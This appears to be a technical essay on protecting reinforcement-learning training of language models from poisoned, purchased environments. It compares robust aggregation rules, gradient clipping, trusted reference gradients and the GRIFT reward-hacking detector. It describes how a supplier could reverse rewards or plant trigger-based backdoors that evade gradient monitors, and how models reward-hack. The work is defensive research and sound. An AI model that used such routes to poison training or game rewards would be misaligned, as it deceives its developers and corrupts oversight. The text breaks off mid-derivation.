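Suppose the true gradients of the honest environments have a variance of 1 around their average, and sampling noise adds a variance of 100 when a gradient is measured from a single prompt. With 10 prompts from each environment, the measured gradients have a variance of 11. With 100 prompts the variance is 2, and with 10,000 it is 1.01. If 5% of the environments are poisoned, Krum's bound on the error falls from 8.3 to 3.6 and then to 2.5, and more prompts barely lower it further.

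Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, say the fundamental limitation of robust training on differing data is that the server can't distinguish honest differences from an attack, even with unlimited data. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive an error term that stays the same however many rounds the training lasts. It is proportional to $\alpha(\sigma^2/K + \zeta^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of bad participants the rule must tolerate, $\sigma^2$ is the sampling noise and $K$ is the number of steps each participant takes between rounds. Raising $K$ averages out the noise but doesn't reduce $\zeta^2$.

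The same analysis shows a further drawback of robust aggregation when a run uses only some of its environments at each step, because an unlucky draw can include many poisoned ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 environments are poisoned and a run samples 25 per step for 1,000 steps. The paper's condition ensures, with 99% probability, that no step contains more than ten poisoned environments. A direct binomial calculation lowers this to eight, but the rule must still tolerate 32% bad gradients in a step when only 5% of all environments are poisoned. The plain average needs no such margin, because lucky and unlucky draws balance out over many steps.

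### Lower bounds for differing sources

A better rule could reduce this error but not eliminate it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if a fraction α of the participants can send anything, no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient below the order of $\alpha\zeta^2$. Allouah and colleagues restate this lower bound in *Fixing by Mixing*.

The consequences are severe when honest gradients are orthogonal. Let $m$ honest environments have mutually orthogonal gradients of norm $a$, and add one poisoned environment. The average of the honest gradients has a squared norm of $a^2/m$, and $\zeta^2 = a^2(m-1)/m$. The lowest possible κ is $f/(n-2f)$, which here equals $1/(m-1)$, so the smallest squared error that any rule can guarantee is

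$$\frac{1}{m-1} \cdot \frac{a^2(m-1)}{m} = \frac{a^2}{m}.$$

This equals the squared norm of the honest update, so a single poisoned environment is enough to make the guarantee compatible with an output of zero. The plain average does better if the poisoned gradient also has norm $a$. With 15 honest environments, it keeps about 70% of the honest update even if the poisoned gradient points directly against it.

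A single number ζ may also be the wrong way to describe the differences. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a fixed limit on heterogeneity excludes even least-squares regression, where the gradients of different workers can move apart without limit as the parameters change. They use a limit with two parts, one constant and one that grows with the honest gradient:

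$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|g_i - \bar g_S\|^2 \le \zeta_0^2 + b^2\,\|\bar g_S\|^2$$

Under this model, they show that robust training breaks down before half the participants are bad. A short calculation suggests where. An update is certain to point roughly the right way only if its error is smaller than $\|\bar g_S\|$. For large gradients this requires $\kappa b^2 < 1$, and since κ is at least $\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$, it also requires

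$$\alpha < \frac{1}{2+b^2}.$$

The limit is 1/3 when $b = 1$ and 1/11 when $b = 3$. Orthogonal gradients of equal length have $b^2 = m - 1$, so the limit is less than one environment, which agrees with the previous calculation.

These are worst cases, but Krum has also failed in experiments with weaker attacks. *Fixing by Mixing* tested robust rules on machines with very different mixtures of digits, and one of the attacks only flipped labels. Krum's best accuracy against that attack was 12.8%, while the geometric median reached 93.9%. Plain averaging reached 98.0% without an attack, but the comparison doesn't include plain averaging under attack. It therefore shows that Krum is a poor choice for such data, but doesn't show that averaging is a good one.

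### A theorem in favour of the mean

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct support for averaging. In its model, some workers have data with any proportion of false labels but otherwise follow the training procedure exactly. For example, an organisation might train a spam filter on its users' reports, some of which mark spam as legitimate mail.

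The theorem assumes that the honest objective is smooth and bounded below, and that the noise in every worker's gradients has bounded variance. It also assumes that honest gradients lie within $\zeta_{\max}$ of their average, and poisoned gradients within $D$ of that same average. The limit $D$ separates label poisoning from a Byzantine attack, where the distance has no limit.

With a fraction α of poisoned workers, the plain average $\bar g$ differs from the honest average $\bar g_H$ by

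$$\bar g - \bar g_H = \alpha\,(\bar g_P - \bar g_H)$$

where $\bar g_P$ is the average of the poisoned gradients. The error is therefore at most $\alpha D$. Peng and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the squared gradient of the honest objective is on average of the order of $\alpha^2 D^2$. For a robust rule, the corresponding term is $\rho^2\zeta_{\max}^2$, where ρ limits the rule's error to a multiple of the largest honest distance. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than the order of $\alpha^2\min(D^2, \zeta_{\max}^2)$ unless it knows who is honest. The average therefore has the best possible order whenever $D$ is no larger than $\zeta_{\max}$, or larger only by a constant factor.

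For softmax regression, a simple classifier, they show that this condition holds when the data differ enough. A false label changes a gradient's direction, but its size still depends on the input. If the inputs have non-negative entries, as pixel values do, $D$ and $\zeta_{\max}$ have upper bounds of the same form. If each class belongs to only one honest worker, $\zeta_{\max}$ is of the same order as its bound. Poisoned gradients then can't lie much farther out than honest ones, provided all workers' inputs are of similar size.

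The theorem shows a smaller difference between the rules than the paper's title suggests. When $D$ and $\zeta_{\max}$ are of the same order, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of $\alpha^2\zeta_{\max}^2/(1-2\alpha)^2$, which is close to the average's for small $\alpha$. The full bounds differ more. With ten workers, one of them poisoned, the proven $\rho$ for the trimmed mean is 1.125, and the corresponding factor for the average is 0.1.

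Peng and colleagues tested this with ten workers, one of which changed each label $y$ to $9-y$ with a set probability. They trained a small neural network on handwritten digits and varied how evenly the digits were spread among the workers. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for some settings. Centered clipping shortens gradients that lie too far from a reference point. FABA repeatedly removes the gradient farthest from the average, and LFighter groups the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

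| Workers' digits | Poisoned worker's labels | Average | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | correct | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| Similar | all flipped | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Different | correct | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| Different | all flipped | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Very different | correct | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
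| Very different | all flipped | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

The average beat the trimmed mean in all 36 combinations of data mixture and flipping probability, though sometimes by a tiny margin. When the workers were very different, the trimmed mean's filtering lost more accuracy with no false labels than the average lost under the full attack.

The average came first among the table's five methods in 21 of the 36 combinations, including every one where the workers differed most but only one where they were most similar. At an intermediate level of difference, FABA and LFighter beat it by 11 points under the full attack. The results therefore support averaging over trimmed means generally, but over the better filters only when honest sources differ greatly or the poisoning is weak. Krum was not tested.

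### Five poisoned sources in a hundred

Suppose five of 100 equally weighted environments are poisoned, and their gradients lie at most 2ζ from the honest average. They then move the plain average by at most 0.05 × 2ζ = 0.1ζ. Krum's coefficient for this case is 6 + 6 × 0.05/0.9 = 6.33, which bounds the squared error at 6.33ζ², so the error is only guaranteed to stay within about 2.5ζ.

| Method | Limit on the error | Poisoned distance at which the average's limit is equal |
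|---|---|---|
| Plain average, poisoned gradients within 2ζ | 0.10ζ | – |
| Lowest κ possible for any rule | 0.24ζ | 4.7ζ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.59ζ | 12ζ |
| Krum | 2.5ζ | 50ζ |

The 2.5ζ is an upper bound on Krum's error, so Krum may do much better in practice. The bound also holds for poisoned gradients of any length, whereas the 0.1ζ depends on the assumed distance. But Krum can't match the average when the honest gradients are orthogonal and equally long. Each honest gradient is then exactly ζ from the honest average, and Krum outputs a single gradient, so its error is ζ whenever it picks an honest one.

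The comparison doesn't depend on the choice of 5%. The average has a smaller limit than the lowest possible κ allows whenever

$$D < \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-2\alpha)}}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\alpha = 1/4$, where it equals 2.83ζ. If poisoned gradients stay less than 2.83ζ from the honest average, no robust rule's worst-case guarantee can match the limit for plain averaging at any poisoned fraction below one half.

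### From poisoned labels to poisoned rewards

Like a worker with false labels, the supplier of a poisoned environment can corrupt the feedback but can't forge the gradient. GRPO also limits the size of the gradient. The squared advantages in a group have a mean of one, so their absolute values have a mean of at most one. Every environment gradient, honest or poisoned, is therefore at most as long as the longest log-probability gradient $v_j$ among its attempts. Peng and colleagues' limit on $D$ has an equivalent here, though how $D$ compares with ζ depends on the environments.

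The developer can also measure the distances instead of assuming them. If $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance of any environment gradient from the plain average, the poisoned ones have moved that average by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,d_{\max}.$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $d_{\max} = 2\zeta$, this is 0.105ζ. The developer still has to assume a value for α, which is the poisoned environments' share of the total weight when weights are unequal. With the same $d_{\max}$, five poisoned environments that supply 30% of the attempts could move the average by 0.86ζ.

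Other parts of the theorem apply less well here. Peng and colleagues justify their limit on noise by noting that poisoned workers change only the labels, not the inputs. A supplier chooses the tasks as well as the rewards, so it can select prompts that produce large or noisy gradients. Classifiers also train on a fixed set of examples, whereas a language model learns from its own attempts. A reward that changes the model's behaviour in one step therefore changes the attempts it learns from later.

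The most serious gap is that the theorem guarantees only a small gradient for the average honest objective, so a narrow attack can still succeed completely. This may have happened in the digit experiment. When the workers' data differed greatly, the full attack lowered accuracy under plain averaging by 9.5 points, roughly what one of the ten digits contributes. In that setting a single worker can hold nearly all the examples of a digit, so the model may have learned the poisoned worker's digits almost entirely wrong.

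A backdoor like the one Guo and colleagues planted is even harder to detect in an overall score, because it appears only when its trigger is present. A shift of 0.1ζ per step in a constant direction adds up to 100ζ over 1,000 steps unless honest gradients oppose it. No honest environment contains the trigger, so the honest gradients don't consistently oppose it. Plain averaging is therefore much better at protecting the skills trained in honest environments than at preventing the model from learning an extra, unwanted one.

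### Legitimate minorities

Filtering also harms honest environments, because a rule that discards outliers discards legitimate minorities too. In the earlier example of 90 gradients of 0 and ten of 1, a robust rule with $f = 10$ has to output 0. If the ten come from environments that teach a rare skill, that skill contributes nothing to the update. The plain average is 0.1, so the skill contributes in proportion to its share of the environments. *Fixing by Mixing* describes the same problem in distributed training, where a server can mistake an honest worker with unusual data for an attacker.

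Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each gradient with its nearest neighbours before aggregation, doesn't stop the minority from being discarded in this example. The 90 zeros stay at 0, and each of the ten ones becomes (10 × 1 + 80 × 0)/90 = 0.11. A trimmed mean then drops those ten values and outputs 0. Mixing does lower the guaranteed limit on Krum's error, from 2.5ζ to 1.8ζ with five poisoned environments in 100, but the developer still has to set $f$ in advance.

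Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which divides the gradients at random into small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. With groups of two, a minority gradient is always averaged with another gradient, and the variance of the honest inputs roughly halves. They prove that bucketing makes Krum and the two medians robust when workers differ, and that adding momentum, a running average of each worker's gradients, gives the best possible rates.

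The drawback of bucketing is that one poisoned gradient spoils its whole group. Five poisoned environments in 100 can spoil five of the 50 pairs, which doubles the bad fraction to 10%. Krum's limit falls to about 1.8ζ, but the trimmed mean's rises slightly, from 0.59ζ to 0.65ζ. Bucketing also depends on how the gradients happen to be grouped. In the *Fixing by Mixing* experiments, Krum reached only 36.1% with bucketing against the worst attack, compared with 70.1% with mixing.

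A newer rule keeps more of the honest gradients. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, start from an estimate of the centre, ignore every gradient beyond a certain radius, move the estimate towards the rest and repeat. They report better results than competing rules in most of their image-classification tests. If the estimate is at the honest average, the radius in their proof is

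$$\tau = \zeta\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

which is 4.4ζ for $\alpha = 5\%$. Poisoned gradients at 2ζ lie well inside it. If no honest gradient lies beyond the radius, the first step of the rule gives exactly the plain average. The rule differs from averaging only when some gradients are very far out, which is where averaging is weakest.

This leniency depends on the assumed poisoned fraction. Wang and colleagues find that the rule stays robust if the server always assumes that about half the participants are bad, but the formula then gives a radius of only ζ. Honest environments farther out would have no influence, so overestimating the poisoned fraction could exclude minorities again. The server must also estimate ζ from data that include the poisoned gradients, and the proof assumes that honest gradients are independent and bounded.

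*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) looks for a different sign of attack, gradients that are too similar. Colluding attackers often send nearly identical gradients to form a tight cluster, while honest workers' gradients vary because their data differ. The rule gives each gradient one score for being reasonably close to the others and a second for variety among its nearest neighbours. It multiplies the scores, drops the $f$ gradients with the lowest products and takes a weighted average of the rest. The evidence comes from image classification experiments with 10 to 100 clients, and the rule requires the number of attackers as an input. The second score could easily mislead for purchased environments, because ten honest environments built from the same template may have very similar gradients, while a single poisoned environment has no colluders with matching gradients.

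Toso and colleagues change the model instead of the aggregation rule. Each participant trains its own final layer, and the server applies robust aggregation only to the layers that all participants share. Once the private layers have captured what is specific to each participant, the honest gradients for the shared layers are more alike, and the guarantee no longer includes a permanent error from heterogeneity. The proof assumes that one shared representation, with a suitable linear final layer for each participant, can explain all the honest data, and that each participant fits its final layer exactly. A developer could give every environment a private output layer during training, but users need one model that handles all kinds of request, so someone would still have to decide how to combine the private layers, including any that learned from a poisoned reward.

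## The case for capping influence and inspecting outliers

Rules that discard outliers can exclude honest environments, while a plain average doesn't limit the influence of a gradient much larger than the rest. One compromise is to keep every environment in the update but cap how far each can move it in one step. People can then use the gradient readings to choose which environments to inspect while the model keeps learning from all of them. An honest supplier with unusual tasks would be inspected but would still influence the model, and the cap would limit the damage from a dishonest supplier until someone found the problem.

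### Clipping each environment

The simplest cap shortens any environment gradient whose norm exceeds a limit τ and leaves its direction alone:

$$g = \sum_i w_i\, g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

An environment with weight $w_i$ then adds a vector of length at most $w_i\tau$ to the update. In the earlier example with five honest gradients near (1, 0) and a poisoned one at (−8, 0), a limit of 1.2 leaves the honest gradients unchanged and shortens the poisoned one to (−1.2, 0). The average becomes (0.63, 0) instead of (−0.5, 0), so the update is smaller than the honest average but points in the same direction.

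Clipping also preserves minority skills. The median and the trimmed mean both output zero for the three orthogonal gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Clipping with a limit of 1 leaves these gradients unchanged, and the update improves all three skills. A lower limit would shorten all three gradients equally.

A single limit on the gradient norm can shrink the gradients of small environments too much, because noise inflates their norms. In the earlier example of a run with many exact-match tasks and few summaries, the measured norms were about 1.25 and 5.9, though the true norms were equal. A limit of 1.5 would cut the summary gradient to a quarter of its length, even though its weight of 0.005 already makes its influence tiny. Capping the weighted norm $w_i\|g_i\|$ makes more sense. It is about 0.43 for the exact-match tasks and 0.03 for the summaries. If one supplier sells six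 environments, the developer should also cap the sum of their weighted gradients, because otherwise the supplier could have up to six times the influence allowed for one environment.

The cap leaves a poisoned gradient of ordinary length unchanged. Under GRPO, a scoring program that reverses its scores produces a gradient exactly as long as the one the correct scores would produce.

### Centred clipping

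A more refined cap limits each gradient's distance from an estimate of the centre instead of its length. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed this rule, called centred clipping. It starts from a point $v$, normally the previous step's aggregate, and computes

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - v)\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|g_i - v\|}\right)$$

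once or several times. Suppose $v$ is (1, 0) in the six-gradient example and τ is 0.3. The honest gradients are all within 0.2 of $v$, so they keep their full effect, which cancels out. The poisoned gradient pulls with a force of 0.3 instead of 9, and the result is (0.95, 0). A poor starting point slows the rule down. From (0, 0), the first pass reaches only about (0.2, 0).

If $v$ is the honest average and no honest gradient is farther than τ from it, a poisoned fraction α can move the result by at most ατ. With 5% poisoned and τ = 2ζ, that limit is 0.1ζ. The plain average has the same limit only if the poisoned gradients happen to lie within 2ζ of the honest average, whereas centred clipping enforces that distance.

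The honest average is unknown in practice, so the proven guarantees are weaker. The original theorem covers poisoned fractions up to 10% and includes a constant of 4,000, which makes it useless as a numerical limit. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the rule that ignores gradients beyond a radius, later proved a better one. They showed that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small distances but only in proportion to large ones. Its robustness coefficient is

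$$\kappa = \frac{4\alpha}{1-2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

For α = 5% this limits the error to 0.60ζ, almost the same as the trimmed mean's 0.59ζ. When outliers all pull in one direction, the remaining bias calculated in the paper, using the radius from its theorem, is 0.24ζ at 5% and 0.58ζ at 20%, so honest differences between environments still allow some harm.

An experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues suggests that centred clipping protects minorities better than rules that pick a central value. They trained a digit classifier on 16 machines with no attackers, using data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Krum and the two medians reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because they ignored the other eight digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean didn't have this problem.

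### Small pushes that add up

A cap limits the harm in one step, but the harm can accumulate over a run. With 16 equally weighted environments, each can add at most τ/16 per step, but pushing in the same direction for 1,000 steps can add up to 62.5τ. Sampling noise grows much more slowly, because independent errors of size σ add up to only about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. A constant push of 0.1σ, too small to see in a single step, overtakes the accumulated noise after 100 steps.

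Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every rule that treats each step independently, including Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean. For a strongly convex objective with curvature μ, such a rule can leave an error of at least order $\alpha\sigma^2/\mu$ no matter how long training lasts, and this error is larger for flatter objectives.

Their remedy is momentum, in which each machine sends a running average of its gradients. Averaging shrinks independent noise but not a constant push. If the newest gradient has a weight of 0.01, the noise falls by a factor of 14, and a push of 0.1σ becomes 1.4 times as large as the remaining noise. They tested centred clipping with momentum on image classification. Under the two attacks designed to accumulate over time, it performed almost as well as training without attackers. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022)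 showed that attackers could redesign those attacks to get around this defence.

Momentum is less useful for separating honest environments from poisoned ones. The proof assumes that all honest machines draw the same kind of data, which would make a lasting difference a sign of dishonesty. But an honest spreadsheet environment also pushes the model in its own direction at every step, because it teaches spreadsheets. A running average would reveal this push as clearly as a poisoned one, so someone would have to look at the tasks to tell them apart. This is the main reason for combining a cap with inspection.

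### Equal norms and conflicting gradients

Researchers who train one model on several tasks have one way to stop any task from dominating, which is to rescale every task's gradient to the same norm. Wu and colleagues' results support this, because tasks with large gradients didn't improve more. In their mix of four tasks, code had squared gradient norms up to 15 times those of a maths task but one of the smallest gains in reward. When they sampled tasks with large gradients more often, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on three maths tasks fell from 69.7% to 66.0%. Capping large gradients may therefore do little harm to the model's performance.

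Equalising also scales up small gradients, which a cap never does. If the typical norm is 1 and a poisoned environment produces a gradient with norm 0.05, equalising multiplies its influence by 20. When the model has almost mastered an environment's tasks, the gradient from that environment is mostly noise, which equalising would amplify.

Another family of methods changes the directions of gradients that conflict. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for pairs with a negative inner product and removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

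$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j \qquad \text{if } \langle g_i, g_j\rangle < 0$$

PCGrad is sensible when the developer wants the model to learn both tasks. But the length of $g_j$ cancels out of its projection formula, so a tiny gradient can remove as much as a large one. Suppose 15 honest environments all produce (1, 0) and a poisoned one produces (−0.01, 0). PCGrad reduces all 16 gradients to zero, so the model learns nothing. The plain average would be (0.94, 0).

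Later methods have a similar weakness. CAGrad, from 2021, searches near the average gradient for the update that most helps whichever task benefits least. If an update works against a poisoned reward, the poisoned environment benefits least, so CAGrad shifts the update towards raising that reward. These methods treat every reward as worth improving, which is reasonable in ordinary multi-task training but wrong when a reward may be poisoned.

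### A trusted reference gradient

To tell which side of a conflict is honest, a developer needs information from outside the group. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have different rewards and must agree on how well a fixed policy performs, when up to $f$ of them may send false messages. It proves that no algorithm can guarantee an equal-weight average of the honest agents' rewards, or even that more than $h - f$ of the $h$ honest agents have any influence. With 13 honest agents and three faulty ones, an algorithm can guarantee influence for at most ten of the honest agents. The agents have no central server, so the result doesn't apply directly to a developer's training run, but it shows the same difficulty in separating an honest minority from a dishonest one.

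A trusted reference gradient supplies some of the missing information. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset, typically 100 examples, and compute its own gradient $g_0$ from it. The server gives each participant a trust score

$$t_i = \max\left(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\right)$$

so any gradient that points against the reference gets a score of zero. It then rescales every gradient to the norm of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by the scores:

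$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 20 malicious participants out of 100. The first two columns of figures give the error rate in per cent. The last gives the success rate of a backdoor that makes the classifier label any image that contains a hidden pattern as a bird.

| Method | No attack | Flipped labels | Backdoor success |
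|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 | 21 | 100 |
| Krum | 54 | 56 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 27 | 96 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25 | 45 | 96 |
| FLTrust | 18 | 18 | 2 |

FLTrust did well against both attacks, but the backdoor result is weak evidence about purchased environments, because the attackers multiplied their updates by 100, which a supplier can't do. Flipping labels is closer to poisoning a reward, and against that attack FLTrust beat plain averaging by three points.

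Cao and colleagues also tested each part of the method on handwritten digits. Without the rule that sets negative scores to zero, the error rate rose from 5% to 28% with no attack and to about 90% under attack. A variant that shortened large gradients but didn't lengthen small ones had an error rate of 6% in every test, so capping gradients worked almost as well as giving them all the same norm. Training only on the server's 100 examples gave an error rate of 21%, so they can't replace the other data.

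Their theorem covers any number of malicious participants, but it assumes that all the data, including the server's, come from one distribution, which is false when environments have different tasks. Suppose the developer has audited only coding tasks, which give the reference (1, 0, 0), and an honest spreadsheet environment produces (0, 1, 0). The cosine between the two is zero, so the spreadsheet environment gets no weight and the model learns nothing from it. An environment that produces (0.9, 0, 0.44), with some unwanted behaviour along the third parameter, gets a score of 0.9. Comparison with the reference penalises gradients that oppose audited skills, but it does not filter out anything extra that comes with those skills.

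Noise makes this worse. If most true cosines with the reference are near zero, the measured ones might be 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02. FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, so these environments would get weights of one third, zero and two thirds, mainly because of noise.

A developer could build the reference from audited tasks covering every skill. With three equally strong orthogonal skills, each honest environment would then have a cosine of 0.58 with the reference. With 100 skills, the cosine falls to 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from noise. A separate reference for each skill would be better, but the developer would then need trustworthy tasks of every kind it buys.

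FLTrust has also done poorly in a test where participants' data differed widely. In *KeTS*, Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) gave each participant a different mixture of classes and had 20% of them send forged updates. On handwritten digits, their defence beat the best of four existing ones, including FLTrust, by more than 24% on average. They argue that FLTrust's small dataset didn't represent the participants' data, so the server often misclassified honest updates as outliers. They were promoting a rival method, but their explanation fits the remark by Cao and colleagues that FLTrust works as long as the server's data don't differ too much from the participants' data.

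### Gradient fingerprints

A reference gradient can hardly guide an inspection of unfamiliar tasks. Gradient Fingerprint, or GRIFT, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, groups a model's responses by their gradients and asks someone to read a few from each group. It looks for reward hacking in responses that earned a high score, including cases where the written reasoning looks sound. It works as follows:

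1. Attach low-rank adapters to the attention matrices in the five layers whose input and output have the lowest average cosine similarity. For each response, compute the gradient of its negative log-probability, given the prompt, with respect to the adapters.
2. Compress this gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the response's fingerprint.
3. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters using k-means, which places each one with the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
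4. Inspect the 16 responses closest to each centre. Label the cluster with more honest responses as honest and the other as hacking.
5. Score every response by its squared distances to the two centres, $d_{\text{hack}}$ and $d_{\text{honest}}$:

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{honest}}} + e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}$$

A response with squared distances of 0.4 to the hacking centre and 0.8 to the honest centre scores 0.60. Higher scores mean hacking is more likely.

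The gradient in step 1 is closely related to $v_j$, the vector that an attempt's advantage multiplies in the policy gradient. The fingerprint is computed without the advantage. It depends on the model, the prompt and the response, so a false score can't change it. GRIFT can therefore show that an environment rewards two different kinds of behaviour, but a person still has to judge whether either is unwanted.

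The experiments covered two kinds of loophole. In maths and code, the prompts contained the correct answer disguised, for example, as a problem number. The researchers classed a response as hacking if the model succeeded with the correct hint but failed when they replaced it with a wrong one. In multiple-choice logic problems, the loophole was guessing, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's reasoning supported its answer. The two rival methods were TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at various points to check how early the model can give the right answer, and a language model that read the responses.

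The measure was F1, which combines the proportion of flagged responses that are hacking with the proportion of hacking responses that the method flags. On logic problems, GRIFT scored about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 40% for the text monitor. On code, the scores were about 80% for GRIFT, 60% for TRACE and 10% for the text monitor. On maths, GRIFT scored 77% at the earliest checkpoint, while TRACE and the text monitor reached at most 53% and 43% in the early steps.

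The comparison somewhat favours GRIFT, because its inspector was GPT-5.3, standing in for a human expert, whereas the text monitor used much weaker models with 32 or 72 billion parameters. The inspection was also less accurate than it looked. In the code experiment, GPT-5.3 judged 94–100% of the examples from the cluster labelled honest to be honest, but only 55–59% of that cluster was honest according to the test with wrong hints. In the other cluster, about 9% was honest, so the labels were the right way round, but the cluster labelled honest still contained many hacking responses.

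GRIFT also fails when almost all responses are of one kind. In maths, its F1 fell to 16% at step 20, when 92% of responses were reward hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits the majority instead of isolating the minority. The same problem would probably arise if only a few of an environment's tasks were poisoned.

Gradient norms would have done little to distinguish hacking responses from honest ones. At the first maths checkpoint, the average norm was 0.23 for hacking responses and 0.24 for honest ones, with a spread of about 0.11 in each group. A cap on norms would have affected both groups alike, so a developer who relies on capping needs another way to find out what the model is learning.

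Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses, kept those with correct answers, removed the likely hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For maths and code, an answer counts as correct only if it stays correct when the model is given a wrong hint.

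| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct responses | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on responses filtered by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses filtered by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

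GRIFT was the best of the three filters on every task. But it closed only about a third of the gap between the starting checkpoint and clean training in maths, and about a fifth in code, so fixing the environment would have been far better than filtering its output.

Both kinds of loophole can occur by accident, and nobody designed them to escape a gradient monitor. GRIFT scores individual responses, so a developer would have to combine the scores to judge an environment, perhaps by tracking the share of its responses in each cluster. Wang and colleagues report a runtime of 2.8 minutes per response. At that rate, 512 responses would take about 24 hours on comparable hardware, so the method suits environments that a faster check has already flagged.

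### A graded response

When an environment gives an unusual reading, the developer should first flag it and leave it in training under its cap. Useful triggers include hitting the cap far more often than before and a sudden change in the leave-one-out cosine. But comparing an environment with its own history isn't enough. Gangwal and colleagues look for participants whose successive updates point in different directions, and they note that false labels produce consistent updates, which their method classifies as honest. A reward that someone poisoned before training began would probably look just as consistent, so reviewers should also examine some environments at random.

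The cap limits how much harm an environment can do while it is being reviewed. If an environment can supply at most one-sixteenth of the length of a typical update, then over a 200-step review it can contribute the equivalent of at most 12.5 full updates, so a developer whose reviews take longer needs a tighter cap.

The next step is to score the saved attempts again with an independent check, such as a second program or a person. Since the attempts don't change, any difference in the gradient comes from the scores. Suppose the environment and the independent check each pass two of eight attempts, but only one attempt passes both. The cosine between the two sets of advantages is then 0.33, so even occasional disagreements show up clearly. If the scores are reversed, the cosine is −1.

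Rescoring can't detect harmful tasks that have an accurate scoring program, as in the backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted, so someone also has to read the tasks and the high-scoring attempts. GRIFT's clusters could help by ensuring that this person sees examples of each kind.

If doubts remain, the developer can temporarily hold the environment out. Two short runs from the same checkpoint, one with the environment and one without, would show which skills and unwanted behaviours it teaches. This test can miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger, but it is still much safer than excluding the environment immediately. Karimireddy and colleagues call an algorithm's permanent removal of a suspected machine "a decision of high risk". Gangwal and colleagues point out that one excluded participant may hold most of the examples of a class. Similarly, one supplier may be the only source of spreadsheet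 tasks.

The developer should reduce the environment's weight only after one of these checks has found a fault. If the fault is an ordinary bug, the supplier can fix the scoring program and the developer can then restore the weight. If there are signs of sabotage, the developer should run the same checks on everything else the supplier has sold. Lowering the weight doesn't undo what the model has already learned, so the developer may also have to return to a checkpoint from before it added the environment to the run.

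## Whether a poisoned reward produces an outlying gradient

A developer who monitors gradients can single out a poisoned environment to discard or inspect only if its gradient looks unusual, and under GRPO it often won't. A supplier that controls the scores can greatly change the direction of its environment's gradient, but can change its length only moderately. A supplier that poisons a small fraction of its tasks barely changes either.

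### What scores can reach

A prompt with $G$ attempts contributes the vector

$$u = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j v_j, \qquad \sum_j A_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j A_j^2 = G$$

to its environment's gradient. A scoring program that can award any number, and not just pass or fail, can produce every set of advantages that meets these two conditions. It can't produce any others, except all zeros when it gives every attempt the same score.

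The conditions limit each advantage. If one attempt has the advantage $a$, the other $G-1$ must add up to $-a$, so their squares add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. All the squares together equal $G$, so $a^2 + a^2/(G-1) \le G$, which gives

$$|a| \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

For groups of eight, the limit is 2.65, which an attempt reaches when it passes and the other seven fail. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives 2.47 for the same case because it uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger.

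There is a similar limit on how far the scores can push the model in a chosen direction. Let $\Delta$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction the supplier wants, and let $c_j = \langle v_j, \Delta\rangle$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

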